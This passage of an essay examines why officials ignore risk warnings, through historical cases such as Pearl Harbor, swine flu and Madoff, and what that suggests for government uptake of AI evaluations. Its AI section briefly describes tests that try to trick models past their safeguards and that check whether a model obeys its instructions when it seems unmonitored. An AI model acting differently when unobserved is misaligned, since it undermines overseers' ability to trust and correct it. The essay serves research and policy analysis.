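# Why Public Officials Fail to Act on Risk Warnings, and What That Predicts for AI Evaluations

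## The steps between a risk signal and official action

In the autumn of 2008, an English council received an email about a fall in an Icelandic bank's credit rating, but nobody opened it. The council then deposited money with the bank, and within weeks Iceland's big banks had failed.

Public bodies fairly often have information somewhere in the organisation that points to a coming loss or disaster, and do not act on it. Historians of military intelligence, scholars of conflict prevention and management researchers have all tried to explain why. The question now also applies to AI, because governments have begun to receive the results of tests of AI models' dangerous capabilities, and it is far from clear that they will act on them. The older cases are useful because their outcomes are known.

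A *risk signal* is any information that raises the estimated chance of a harm, such as a downgraded credit rating, a test result or a complaint. A *warning* is a risk signal that someone deliberately sends to a person or body able to act on it. The Icelandic bank's lower rating was a risk signal from the day it became public, and it became a warning when someone emailed it to the council. *Uptake* is a change in what a public body does because of a warning. A body that only reads and praises a warning has not taken it up, and neither has a council that moves its money for another reason on the day the warning arrives. A lack of uptake does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because a body may read a warning carefully and decide, on good grounds, to carry on as before.

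A warning has to pass five steps before uptake happens:

1. It arrives at a body that could act.
2. Someone able to judge it reads it and believes it.
3. The law and the body's own rules permit action.
4. The people who decide think that acting is worth what it will cost them.
5. Someone has to answer for it if the body does nothing.

The later sections take the steps in this order. The order is a little artificial, because officials feel the duty to answer for their decisions from the start. A manager who expects awkward questions about an email later is more likely to open it now. Keeping the steps separate also helps when thinking about remedies. A more accurate forecast makes a warning easier to believe, but it doesn't give a body legal power it lacks, or give an official who would lose by acting a reason to act.

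### Where scholars have placed the failure

The oldest of the main explanations is that the failure happens early, when officials have to read a warning and believe it. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied the Japanese attack of December 1941 on the American fleet in Hawaii. She wanted to explain how the attack succeeded when the United States was so well informed. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted both Japan's diplomatic moves and its military deployments. But the relevant pieces of evidence were spread across several agencies, and nobody at the centre put them together. Some got lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Ordinary bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept still others from people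 who needed them.

Wohlstetter called the misleading signals noise, but they were not worthless. It was reasonable in 1941 to expect Japan to advance southward, and it did so that December. Wohlstetter also argues that the danger looks clear in hindsight because people now know which signals were true, which officials at the time did not.

In the book's foreword, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling found it disquieting that Pearl Harbor was "a supremely ordinary blunder". He thought poor skill at reading signals was a smaller danger than "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials watch for a few familiar threats and give little thought to likelier ones.

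By the 1990s the emphasis had moved from reading warnings to acting on them. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997), written for the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, examines attempts to stop conflicts before they start. Specialists in that field agreed that preventive action could not succeed without early warning, but warnings did not lead to action. The term *warning-response gap*, for the gap between the arrival of a warning and action on it, comes from Alexander George and Jane Holl's work. Forecasts improved, but researchers still lamented that decision-makers made little use of them. Many designers of early-warning systems had assumed that better forecasts would produce faster responses.

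*Systemic Disconnects* (Wulf and Debiel, 2010) asks why regional organisations make so little use of the conflict warnings they collect. The African Union, for example, runs its own risk assessments. The paper's reasons include rigid institutions, a lack of capacity, and reports too general to give decision-makers anything specific to decide. Wulf and Debiel think the most important reason is probably political: governments are unwilling or unable to react. Some governments even keep the regional body weak at early warning, so the failure can begin before any warning is issued.

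Monnier, Benett and colleagues also argue, in *Warning Without Response*, that weak evidence is no longer the obstacle. They blame officials' aversion to acting, unclear triggers for a response, and accountability that no one fully holds. They cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on prevention returns between 26 and 75 dollars in countries that have not yet had a conflict. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about wars that did not happen. But even if the true figure is a tenth as large, the public as a whole would gain more from prevention than it spends, and governments still underfund it. This is why the fourth step refers to the cost *to those who decide*. A minister who funds prevention bears the cost now, and the return goes to other people later, possibly in another country.

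Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins gave the broadest account in their 2004 book on what they called predictable surprises. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* restates their definition: events that catch an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate them. The causes are cognitive, organisational and political. People discount the future too steeply and give little weight to harms they cannot easily picture. Each agency holds only part of the information, and none is responsible for preventing the disaster. Small groups with a lot at stake lobby against precautions that would benefit a large, inattentive majority. Bazerman argues that these causes operate together, and that people who explain a failure tend to pick one cause, fix it and leave the others in place.

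In a 1990 experiment, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people whether they would vaccinate children against a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000, when the vaccine itself would kill a smaller number. Many refused, even when refusing meant five additional deaths. They were more averse to causing harm by acting than to allowing greater harm by not acting. The participants were not officials making decisions at work, so the experiment cannot show how strong the effect is in government. But an official who acts on a warning and turns out to be wrong has visibly caused a loss, while one who does nothing usually has not, so officials' incentives probably also favor inaction.

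Wohlstetter and Bazerman disagree about whether officials had enough information beforehand. Bazerman's main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government knew that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and that hijackers had tried to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower in 1994. In 1995 it learned of a plot to hijack eleven American airliners at once. Official reports had also described lax screening at airports. A reader of Wohlstetter will object that anyone can compile such a list afterwards by picking out the signals that turned out to be relevant.

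Bazerman grants that nobody could have known the date, the targets or the number of planes, but he argues that the useful precaution did not depend on those details. Sealing the cockpit doors of every airliner flying in the United States would have cost about a billion dollars, and he holds that it would have prevented the attacks. So the disagreement is largely about the remedy. Noise is a poor excuse for inaction when one affordable measure covers most versions of a threat, but a much better one when each version calls for a different and expensive response, as when a navy must decide which ocean to watch.

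### How each failure looks from outside

Someone who sent a warning usually sees only the body's outward conduct, and has to guess from that where the warning stopped.

A sender who hears nothing back can't tell whether a warning never arrived or the office read it and dismissed it. A named official can easily settle whether it arrived by confirming receipt. In a related recommendation, Wulf and Debiel say that a conflict warning system should clearly define whom it will alert and who must respond at each level of authority.

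Officials who disbelieve a warning rarely say so. Instead, they thank the sender, file the document and ask for more information. Monnier and colleagues observe that governments and donors typically want more data and more certainty before they act. The request may be sincere, but if nobody can say which further finding would change the decision, more data will not help.

When permission is the obstacle, officials often accept that the danger is real but say they aren't allowed to act. Sometimes that is true, as when a public buyer doubts a supplier but has no legal ground for refusing it. At other times the rule is an excuse, and the sender of the warning can find out by asking which rule prevents action and who could change it.

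Unwillingness to pay is the failure outsiders most easily misread, because officials have good reason to disguise it. "We are not convinced" sounds better than "it would cost us too much". George W. Bush's administration implied that it did not recognise the problem of climate change, and Bazerman interpreted those statements as political cover for a decision to put other things first. He also describes the typical sequence of excuses, from "there is no problem" through "we are not responsible" to "it's too expensive to fix". When an objection changes as soon as someone answers it, cost is a likely reason, but that inference can be wrong because people sometimes change their minds for honest reasons.

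When no one is accountable for acting on a warning, it moves from one office to another, and each treats it as mainly someone else's concern. Schelling's foreword, as excerpted by SKMurphy, lists dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is looking after among the ingredients of surprise. After a disaster, an inquiry finds many people who knew something and nobody whose job it was to act. Bazerman says that the FBI, the CIA, the aviation regulator, the White House and Congress all had part of the information before the 11 September attacks, and that no one has had to answer for the result.

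Even a watchdog that assigns blame may later retract it. After the Icelandic losses, the Audit Commission, which then audited English councils, called seven authorities "negligent". Public Finance (2009) reported that the Commission withdrew the word after Kent County Council and the London Borough of Havering moved towards legal action.

### What an AI risk evaluation is, and who makes one

An AI risk evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's dangerous capabilities, its behavior, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The evaluations that matter most to governments test *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

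In outline, testers choose a harm, write tasks that stand in for parts of it, run the model on the tasks many times and score the results. To test capability, they might have the model try to break into a practice computer network. To test behaviour, they might check whether it still follows its instructions when its situation suggests that nobody is monitoring it. To test safeguards, they try to trick it into giving help that it should refuse. They then compare the score with, for example, that of human experts or earlier models, or with a threshold that the developer fixed in advance.

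The result is usually a number, and an official still has to work out what risk it implies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. An official might infer that a hacking ability that a company now keeps behind safeguards will be available to everyone in about half a year. But the finding doesn't include the probability of an attack or the cost of a response. Someone in government has to estimate both, and doing that well takes some expertise.

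Four kinds of organisation produce these tests. The first is developers, who test their own models before release and publish much of what they find in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. Developers know their models best, but they stand to lose most if a government acts on a bad result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It says it tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments about emerging risks. But it cannot require companies to give it access to their models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on their goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*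 (Kelly, 2026) reported that two of the most important companies looked likely to hold models back. If they do, the process fails before the first step because nobody has run the test.

The American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department. The government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions it made with the centre to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing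 its own research.

METR, an independent American non-profit, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, in hours of skilled human work. It needs companies' cooperation to get access to unreleased models, and it usually publishes its findings in public reports.

So the same finding can reach a government as a public document, a private briefing or a ready-made test, and the form affects whether it counts as a warning. A system card on a company's website is a risk signal. Under the definitions above, it becomes a warning only when someone sends it to an official who could act on it. A letter to such an official already meets that condition. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November to the one person in Britain with authority over every department, and his office published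 it the next day.

Most of what AISI learns must go through more steps before it leads to official action, because the institute does not regulate anyone. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Its staff can understand and believe a test result as well as anyone in government, but if the result calls for restricting a company, they have to persuade someone else to impose the restriction.

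## How to tell whether a warning was wrongly ignored

Governments get far more warnings than they can act on, and most of the predicted harms never happen. Before calling officials negligent, a reviewer has to establish what they could have known at the time and whether acting on it would have been worthwhile. After a disaster, people tend to overestimate how much officials could have known, and they often forget to ask the second question.

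### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; reprint of a 1975 paper) tested how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of what was foreseeable. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false.

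Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment. In all 24 comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely once they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who had not read an ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who believed the British had won gave them a 57% chance. The ending also changed which facts students considered important. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it fairly irrelevant.

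Trying to set the outcome aside barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students who had read an ending were asked to answer as they would have without it, and they still rated it 9.2 points too high. In a third, students were asked to guess the answers of people elsewhere who had not read an ending, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. Members of an inquiry who promise to disregard hindsight are in much the same position.

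Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One from 2021 repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a moderate effect, but the other two, from 2024 and 2025, did not find it. The bias is probably real, but subtracting ten points won't reliably correct for it.

Even a small shift in the estimated probability of an unlikely harm can reverse the verdict on a decision. In Fischhoff's experiments, students who did not know the outcome gave the least likely ending a 6% chance, while those who thought it had happened gave it 12%. If officials should act on any risk above 10%, a decision not to act looks sensible to the first group and negligent to the second.

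The practical test therefore relies on what people wrote before the outcome, especially any probabilities they gave. Later recollections are much weaker evidence, even from people who say they predicted the outcome. Fischhoff describes another study, in which people predicted the results of Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened.

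In a 1978 article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the major ones came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less from analysts who miss the relevant data. He also doubted the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or planning for the worst case, because he thought they either took more time than leaders have or created new problems while solving old ones. In a later book he wrote that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

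Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work: accurate signals always exist somewhere in the system before a major failure, and major failures will happen anyway. If that is right, finding a correct warning in the files after a disaster is almost no evidence that officials were careless, because an inquiry would find one even if they had been careful. The inquiry also has to ask how the warning looked beside the others that arrived that month.

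Even if some intelligence failures are inevitable, as Betts argues, an official can still be at fault for a particular one, just as a person can be at fault for a house fire in a city where some fires are inevitable.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for when a warning justifies action. Richardson derives it in *Predictability and economic value*, written for the European weather centre ECMWF. Someone can either take a precaution that costs C or go without it and lose L if the bad event happens.

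| | The harm happens | The harm does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

Acting costs C whether or not the event happens. Not acting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so over many such decisions it costs p × L on average. Acting costs less on average when C is less than p × L, so the rule is to act when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose an engineer warns a town that a footbridge has a 4% chance of collapsing this winter. Bracing it would cost £50,000, and a collapse would cost £2 million. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 2.5%, which is lower than the chance of collapse, so the town should brace the bridge. Leaving it alone costs £80,000 on average (4% of £2 million), which is £30,000 more than the bracing.

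The table assumes that the precaution works completely, but few precautions do. Suppose bracing the bridge would only halve the chance of collapse, from 8% to 4%. The town would then pay £50,000 and still have a 4% chance of losing £1 million, for an average cost of £90,000. Leaving the bridge alone costs £80,000 on average, so the town should not brace it, although the engineer's warning has not changed. If a precaution prevents a fraction e of the expected loss, it is worth taking when p is greater than C/(e × L), so halving its effectiveness doubles the probability needed to justify it. Officials who leave the bridge alone in this case have decided correctly, even if it later collapses, which has an 8% chance of happening.

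Under this rule, "it was unlikely" is a defence only if the official can say how unlikely the event was and compare that probability with C/L. Richardson lists estimates of C/L from real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. With ratios this low, people should often take precautions against events that probably won't happen.

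The rule needs a reliable probability, which forecasters can check against thousands of past days but officials usually can't. The rule also requires measuring every consequence, including deaths, in the same units. And it aims for the lowest average loss, while a government facing a catastrophe may care more about avoiding the worst case. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) works through an event with a 1 in 30 chance and a C/L of 0.1. Minimising the average loss means accepting false alarms on about 8% of the occasions when the event doesn't occur. Limiting the largest losses means accepting them on 23%, and the difference widens for rarer events.

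A test of whether officials were negligent should use the costs and losses of the public they serve as C and L, even though officials often decide what to do based on their own costs.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

A fair test of negligence must also consider cases where officials acted and the harm never came. A well-documented American case began in January 1976 with a flu outbreak at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit died. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in four cases as swine flu. Experts believed a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested up to 500 recruits had caught swine flu from one another. But by early March, a worldwide search had found no other outbreak among people.

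Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the decision at the request of the US health secretary. Most of the experts who advised the CDC seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not debate these numbers at their meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended making vaccine and giving it to the whole population. President Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations started on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people by mid-December.

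The pandemic never came, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal nerve disorder, in vaccinated people. Vaccination seemed to multiply the risk by eleven, though the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. More than 450 people developed the syndrome, according to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*. A *New York Times* article called the programme a "fiasco", and the next administration replaced Sencer.

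Whether acting was a mistake depends on how much of the loss the programme could have prevented. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without preventive measures. Dividing the $135 million by that gives a C/L of about 2.3%, near the bottom of the range of probabilities the experts gave privately. If the programme could have prevented the whole loss, nearly every expert's estimate would have justified it. But only about a fifth of Americans took the vaccine. If that would have prevented a fifth of the loss, the threshold rises to about 11%, and many of the experts' estimates were probably below it.

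That arithmetic is crude because it leaves out what the states spent, the harm from side effects, and the protection that vaccinated people give to others. Schoenbaum and colleagues did a more careful analysis, which also depended on how many people would accept the vaccine. They found that, with a 10% chance of an epidemic, a programme for adults aged 25 and over was economically justified if more than 59% of them accepted. The country as a whole fell far short of that. So the officials' estimate of the odds was probably good enough, and their worst assumption was that almost everyone would get vaccinated.

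They had not examined that assumption because their reasoning gave the cost of acting almost no weight. *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, reports how one adviser, Reuel Stallones, later explained the logic. There could be a pandemic or not, and a programme or not, and public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. In the cost-loss rule, this sets C, the cost of acting, at zero, so any probability above zero justifies action. Sencer and the assistant secretary for health also refused to give their superiors a number for the chance of a pandemic. Without that number, Ford had no way to tell in July whether the odds had fallen since March.

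Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer treated making the vaccine and injecting people as one decision, though they had different deadlines. Production was urgent because manufacturers had just finished the next season's supply, and the roosters that fertilised the eggs would soon go to slaughter, after which production could not restart for months. Injections could have waited. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had wanted to pause for more evidence before anyone used the vaccine, and Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that a second outbreak of a set size could have been the trigger for starting injections. This weakens the simple rule, which treats every choice as now or never. Often an official can take a smaller step now that keeps open the option of acting later, and the official's choice should then be compared with that step.

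Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defended the decision to vaccinate. Officials had feared that the disease would spread faster than they could vaccinate, and in 1918 several months had passed between the first outbreak and the widespread ones. When lives are at stake, they argue, it is better to overreact than to underreact. The officials' fear was reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for manufacturing vaccine early than for injecting it early. People who work on AI policy call a similar choice, between acting early on thin evidence and waiting too long, the "evidence dilemma".

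The case also suggests that officials don't always find inaction safer. A CDC staff member told Neustadt and Fineberg that the agency faced "a no-win situation". If a pandemic came, millions of people would be angry that they couldn't get the vaccine in time, and if it didn't, the public would accuse the agency of crying wolf. The staff chose to act because preventing disease was their profession. They then faced the consequences of being wrong very publicly, which other officials will have noticed.

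A false alarm can also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith point out that the cost-loss rule describes how people *should* respond, and they add to it the probability that people will act on a warning at all. If false alarms lower that probability, sending every warning that passes the rule may prevent less harm than sending fewer. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the swine flu programme had a small net effect on the general public's trust, but admitted that nobody had good information.

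Anyone who calls officials negligent for ignoring a warning of a 5% risk should also be prepared to defend them for acting on twenty such warnings, even though the harm would not have occurred in about nineteen of those cases.

### Why a list of disasters is the wrong sample

Books and inquiries about ignored warnings usually start from a disaster and look back for the warning. This can show how a warning failed, but not how often warnings fail.

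Suppose 100 offices each receive a warning of a harm that has a 5% chance of happening, and acting always prevents it. If 80 offices act, about one of the remaining 20 will suffer the harm. If only 10 act, four or five of the other 90 will. In both cases an inquiry will find an ignored warning behind every disaster, so a list of disasters would suggest that officials ignore all warnings, whether they actually ignore 20% or 90%.

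Warnings that worked are missing from the record because no disaster followed. War Room, a US Army War College publication, says in its introduction to an interview with Betts that intelligence successes, such as thwarted attacks, far outnumber failures but attract less attention.

A better sample includes everyone who received the information, whatever happened to them later. A group of public bodies that responded differently to the same signal, as English councils did before the Icelandic bank failures, comes close. A full count started before anyone knew the results is better still. Few such counts exist for warnings, but researchers have made them for other kinds of information that officials could act on.

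### How often officials act on what they learn

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up with 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019. The cities ran the trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to how governments communicate. A city might, for example, send two versions of a letter to different residents and compare the responses. The researchers asked the departments whether they had used the tested change in their later communications.

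The cities had adopted the change they tested in 27% of cases. They had chosen to run the trials on their own residents, and the changes were usually cheap. DellaVigna and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that the barriers to adoption were low compared with most contexts. They also asked experts and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how far cities would follow the evidence.

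Cities were only slightly more likely to adopt a change when its trial found a statistically significant benefit. According to figures quoted in Collins's *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, they adopted 25% of the changes that seemed to make things worse, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, but with only 73 trials that difference could be due to chance.

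The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested the change in a communication it already sent. If a sentence added to an annual bill works, staff only have to leave it there the following year, whereas someone has to take on the job of sending an entirely new letter. New letters also cost money, so DellaVigna and colleagues checked electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, and found the same pattern. They conclude that the main obstacle is organisational inertia. However, even an email takes staff time, so the check does not entirely separate inertia from cost.

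*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings, giving more weight to larger studies. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers work, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send them.

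The Brazilian figure is the better measure of uptake because it compares mayors who received the information with mayors who did not. The American 27% includes cities that would have made the change whatever the trial had found, and the 25% adoption rate for changes that seemed to backfire suggests there were quite a few such cities. The ten-point effect in Brazil is modest for a simple policy that works. The information made no difference in about nine in ten municipalities, which either would have sent the letters anyway or still didn't send them.

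The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has a much better record. By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had issued five years earlier, according to the news site Legis1. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports separately on its work since 2011 on duplicate programmes and possible savings. Of the 2,148 items from that work, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 72% and partly addressed another 5% by March 2026. That also adds up to 77%, but the two figures count different things.

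Unlike most warnings, each GAO recommendation names an agency and an action, and GAO keeps checking whether the agency has done it. But the implementation rate counts a small correction to a form the same as a major reform, so an agency can have a high rate and still leave the hardest recommendations undone. Legis1 reports that NASA had 46 recommendations open in August 2026 and had made no progress over the previous year on the four that GAO had marked as priorities, which covered matters such as the costs of the Artemis moon programme and cybersecurity. Five years is also a long time to wait when a warning is about something that may happen within months.

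### Applying these rates to rare, large harms

None of these figures measures how often officials act on warnings of disaster, and it isn't obvious whether they would overstate or understate that rate. Officials who won't keep a cheap improvement that worked in their own trial seem unlikely to pay for an expensive precaution against something that may never happen. By that reasoning, 27% would be close to the highest rate we could expect. But the rate could be higher, because a possible pandemic reaches the president and a rewritten letter doesn't. In 1976 the White House announced a vaccination programme for the entire population less than seven weeks after the CDC identified the virus, although most of the experts put the odds of a pandemic at 20% or less.

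The pattern in the American cities is more likely to apply to warnings than the percentage is. If existing routines matter more than strong evidence, a public body should be more likely to act on a warning that asks it to change something it already does, such as adding an item to an inspection, than on one that asks for a new programme. This is a prediction, because DellaVigna and colleagues did not test warnings.

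We also can't tell from a rate of inaction how often the inaction was wrong. A city that drops a free improvement that worked has almost certainly made a mistake, but a government that ignores 73% of its warnings may be right every time, if the probability in each case was below the threshold for acting. To find out, someone would have to list every warning a body received in a given year, with the probability, the cost of acting and the likely effect of acting as they stood at the time, and record what the body did.

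Even with such a list, waiting to see what happened would not settle much. If a body receives 50 independent warnings, each about a harm with a true probability of 2%, there is about a 36% chance that none of the harms occurs, and critics will then say that the senders exaggerated. When harms are this rare, whoever judges the officials has to understand the subject well enough to examine the reasoning behind each estimate.

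## Expertise: reading and believing the warning

Between June 1992 and December 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the investment industry, received six substantive complaints about the money manager Bernard Madoff. Its staff looked into him five times without discovering that he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. The fraud ended only when Madoff confessed. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), chairman Christopher Dodd put the theft at $50 billion, though that figure includes profits Madoff had made up.

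The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. His office searched about 3.7 million emails, interviewed 122 people and issued a 457-page report on 31 August 2009, which he summarised for the committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). Kotz found no evidence that ties to the Madoff family had influenced the staff's work or that senior officials had interfered with it. So the staff mostly failed at reading and believing the warnings, though some also thought that checking would take too long, and one team feared legal trouble if it contacted the funds that invested with Madoff.

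### The complaints

1. In 1992, SEC staff heard that an unregistered company was offering "100%" safe investments. They suspected a Ponzi scheme and learned that the company placed all its clients' money with Madoff.
2. In May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005, Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst in Boston, submitted versions of the same complaint.
3. In May 2003, a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was really trading on the scale he claimed.
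4. In April 2004, examiners found emails inside another investment firm explaining why Madoff must be misrepresenting his trades.
5. In October 2005, an anonymous investor reported having withdrawn more than $5 million because of suspicions about Madoff.
6. In December 2006, a "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff had kept gains belonging to a wealthy client. In March 2008, the same person added that he kept two sets of records.

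The 2004 emails were a risk signal rather than a warning, because nobody had sent them to the SEC. Two sceptical articles about Madoff in the financial press in 2001 were also risk signals.

Madoff said that he bought shares in large companies and limited his risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. An investor can pay for protection against a fall by selling someone else the gains above a certain level. The strategy was common, but it should make less money when the market does badly, and Madoff's returns barely varied. He also claimed to manage so much money that protecting it would have taken more options than the exchange traded. The only alternative was private contracts, and nobody could find the firms that had supposedly signed them with him.

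Markopolos's 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He allowed a slight chance that the profits were real and came from front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the price change. Susan Forray later analysed the reported returns in *The Rat Without a Tail* and found them nearly impossible.

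### The check that nobody finished

If Madoff's trades never happened, the organisations that record trades and hold shares would have no trace of them. According to FTI Consulting, a firm Kotz hired, the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to check with such an organisation. SEC staff came close to doing so each time they looked into Madoff.

| Inquiry | What staff looked into | How far the outside check got |
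|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination and investigation | Mainly Madoff's associate | Staff got the share depository's records from Madoff himself |
| 2004 examination, Washington | Front-running | Staff drafted a request to the industry's own regulator, the NASD, but never sent it |
| 2005 examination, New York | Front-running and unfair sharing of profitable trades | Barclays, which Madoff had named, reported no recent transactions in his account, and nobody followed up |
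| 2006 investigation | Whether Madoff should register as an adviser, and what his investors had been told | The NASD reported no options positions on the date in question, and staff took no further steps |

Kotz's office describes in *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) how FTI later ran the check itself. FTI looked at a few days in March 2005 and a sample of the stocks Madoff claimed to have traded for one client. For every stock on every day, that client's supposed trades exceeded all the trades Madoff's entire firm had reported.

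The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, so an inquiry would probably find a few good ones about any large fraud. But the SEC's handling of Madoff also fails when judged more fairly, by what people wrote at the time. The examiners who found the 2004 emails thought they showed "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all". If the check cost $100,000 in staff time and would have stopped $1 billion in further losses, the cost-loss rule would justify it even at odds of one in 10,000.

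### Staff who could not judge the strategy

The hedge fund manager's complaint had not mentioned front-running, but the Washington team looked for it because that was the team's area of expertise. Colleagues who examined investment advisers would have known to verify the returns and find out who held the assets, but the team never consulted them.

In New York, managers delayed the examination so they could assign an examiner who supposedly understood options, and it began eight months after the emails came to light. They did not ask other SEC offices for help. Madoff then said he had stopped using options, and the team dropped the subject, although his claim contradicted the emails and the press articles.

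Kotz found that the staff who investigated Markopolos's complaint were relatively inexperienced and failed to appreciate the significance of his analysis. Members of one examination team had little experience of trading in shares and options and came from "general litigation", according to a passage of Kotz's report quoted in Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. Markopolos also doubted that the New York branch chief had the mathematical background to understand the violations, as he wrote in an email, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, which he forwarded to Kotz in 2009.

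The SEC probably needed expertise more for understanding the answers than for asking the questions. Writing to the NASD takes no mathematics, and staff did it in the last investigation. The answer, that there were no options, should have alarmed them, but someone who doesn't know that the strategy depends on options may not see why that matters.

Even so, the expertise needed was not extraordinary. Kotz found that many private firms had decided against investing with Madoff after basic checks, without any power to demand his records. For example, Peak Partners, a Geneva investment firm, told Matthias Knab how one of its partners had worked out the truth by piecing together outside information, and Knab published the account alongside Markopolos's submission.

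### Teams that did not share what they knew

The SEC's Washington and New York examinations of Madoff's firm were open at the same time, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned the Washington examination to the New York team in May 2005. Washington's staff had not entered their examination in the SEC's tracking system. They then sent New York their papers without a summary of findings or open questions.

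Information also got lost inside each team. Some of the Washington examiners said they had seen only part of the hedge fund manager's complaint, or none of it, and the New York examiners testified that their assistant director had not shown them Barclays' reply.

The evidence on Madoff was split between two teams, much as the evidence in Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor was spread across several agencies. But a single complaint about Madoff was enough to justify the decisive check, so sharing probably mattered less than expertise. Both teams were looking for front-running, and pooling their evidence would not have changed that.

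### Discounting the sender

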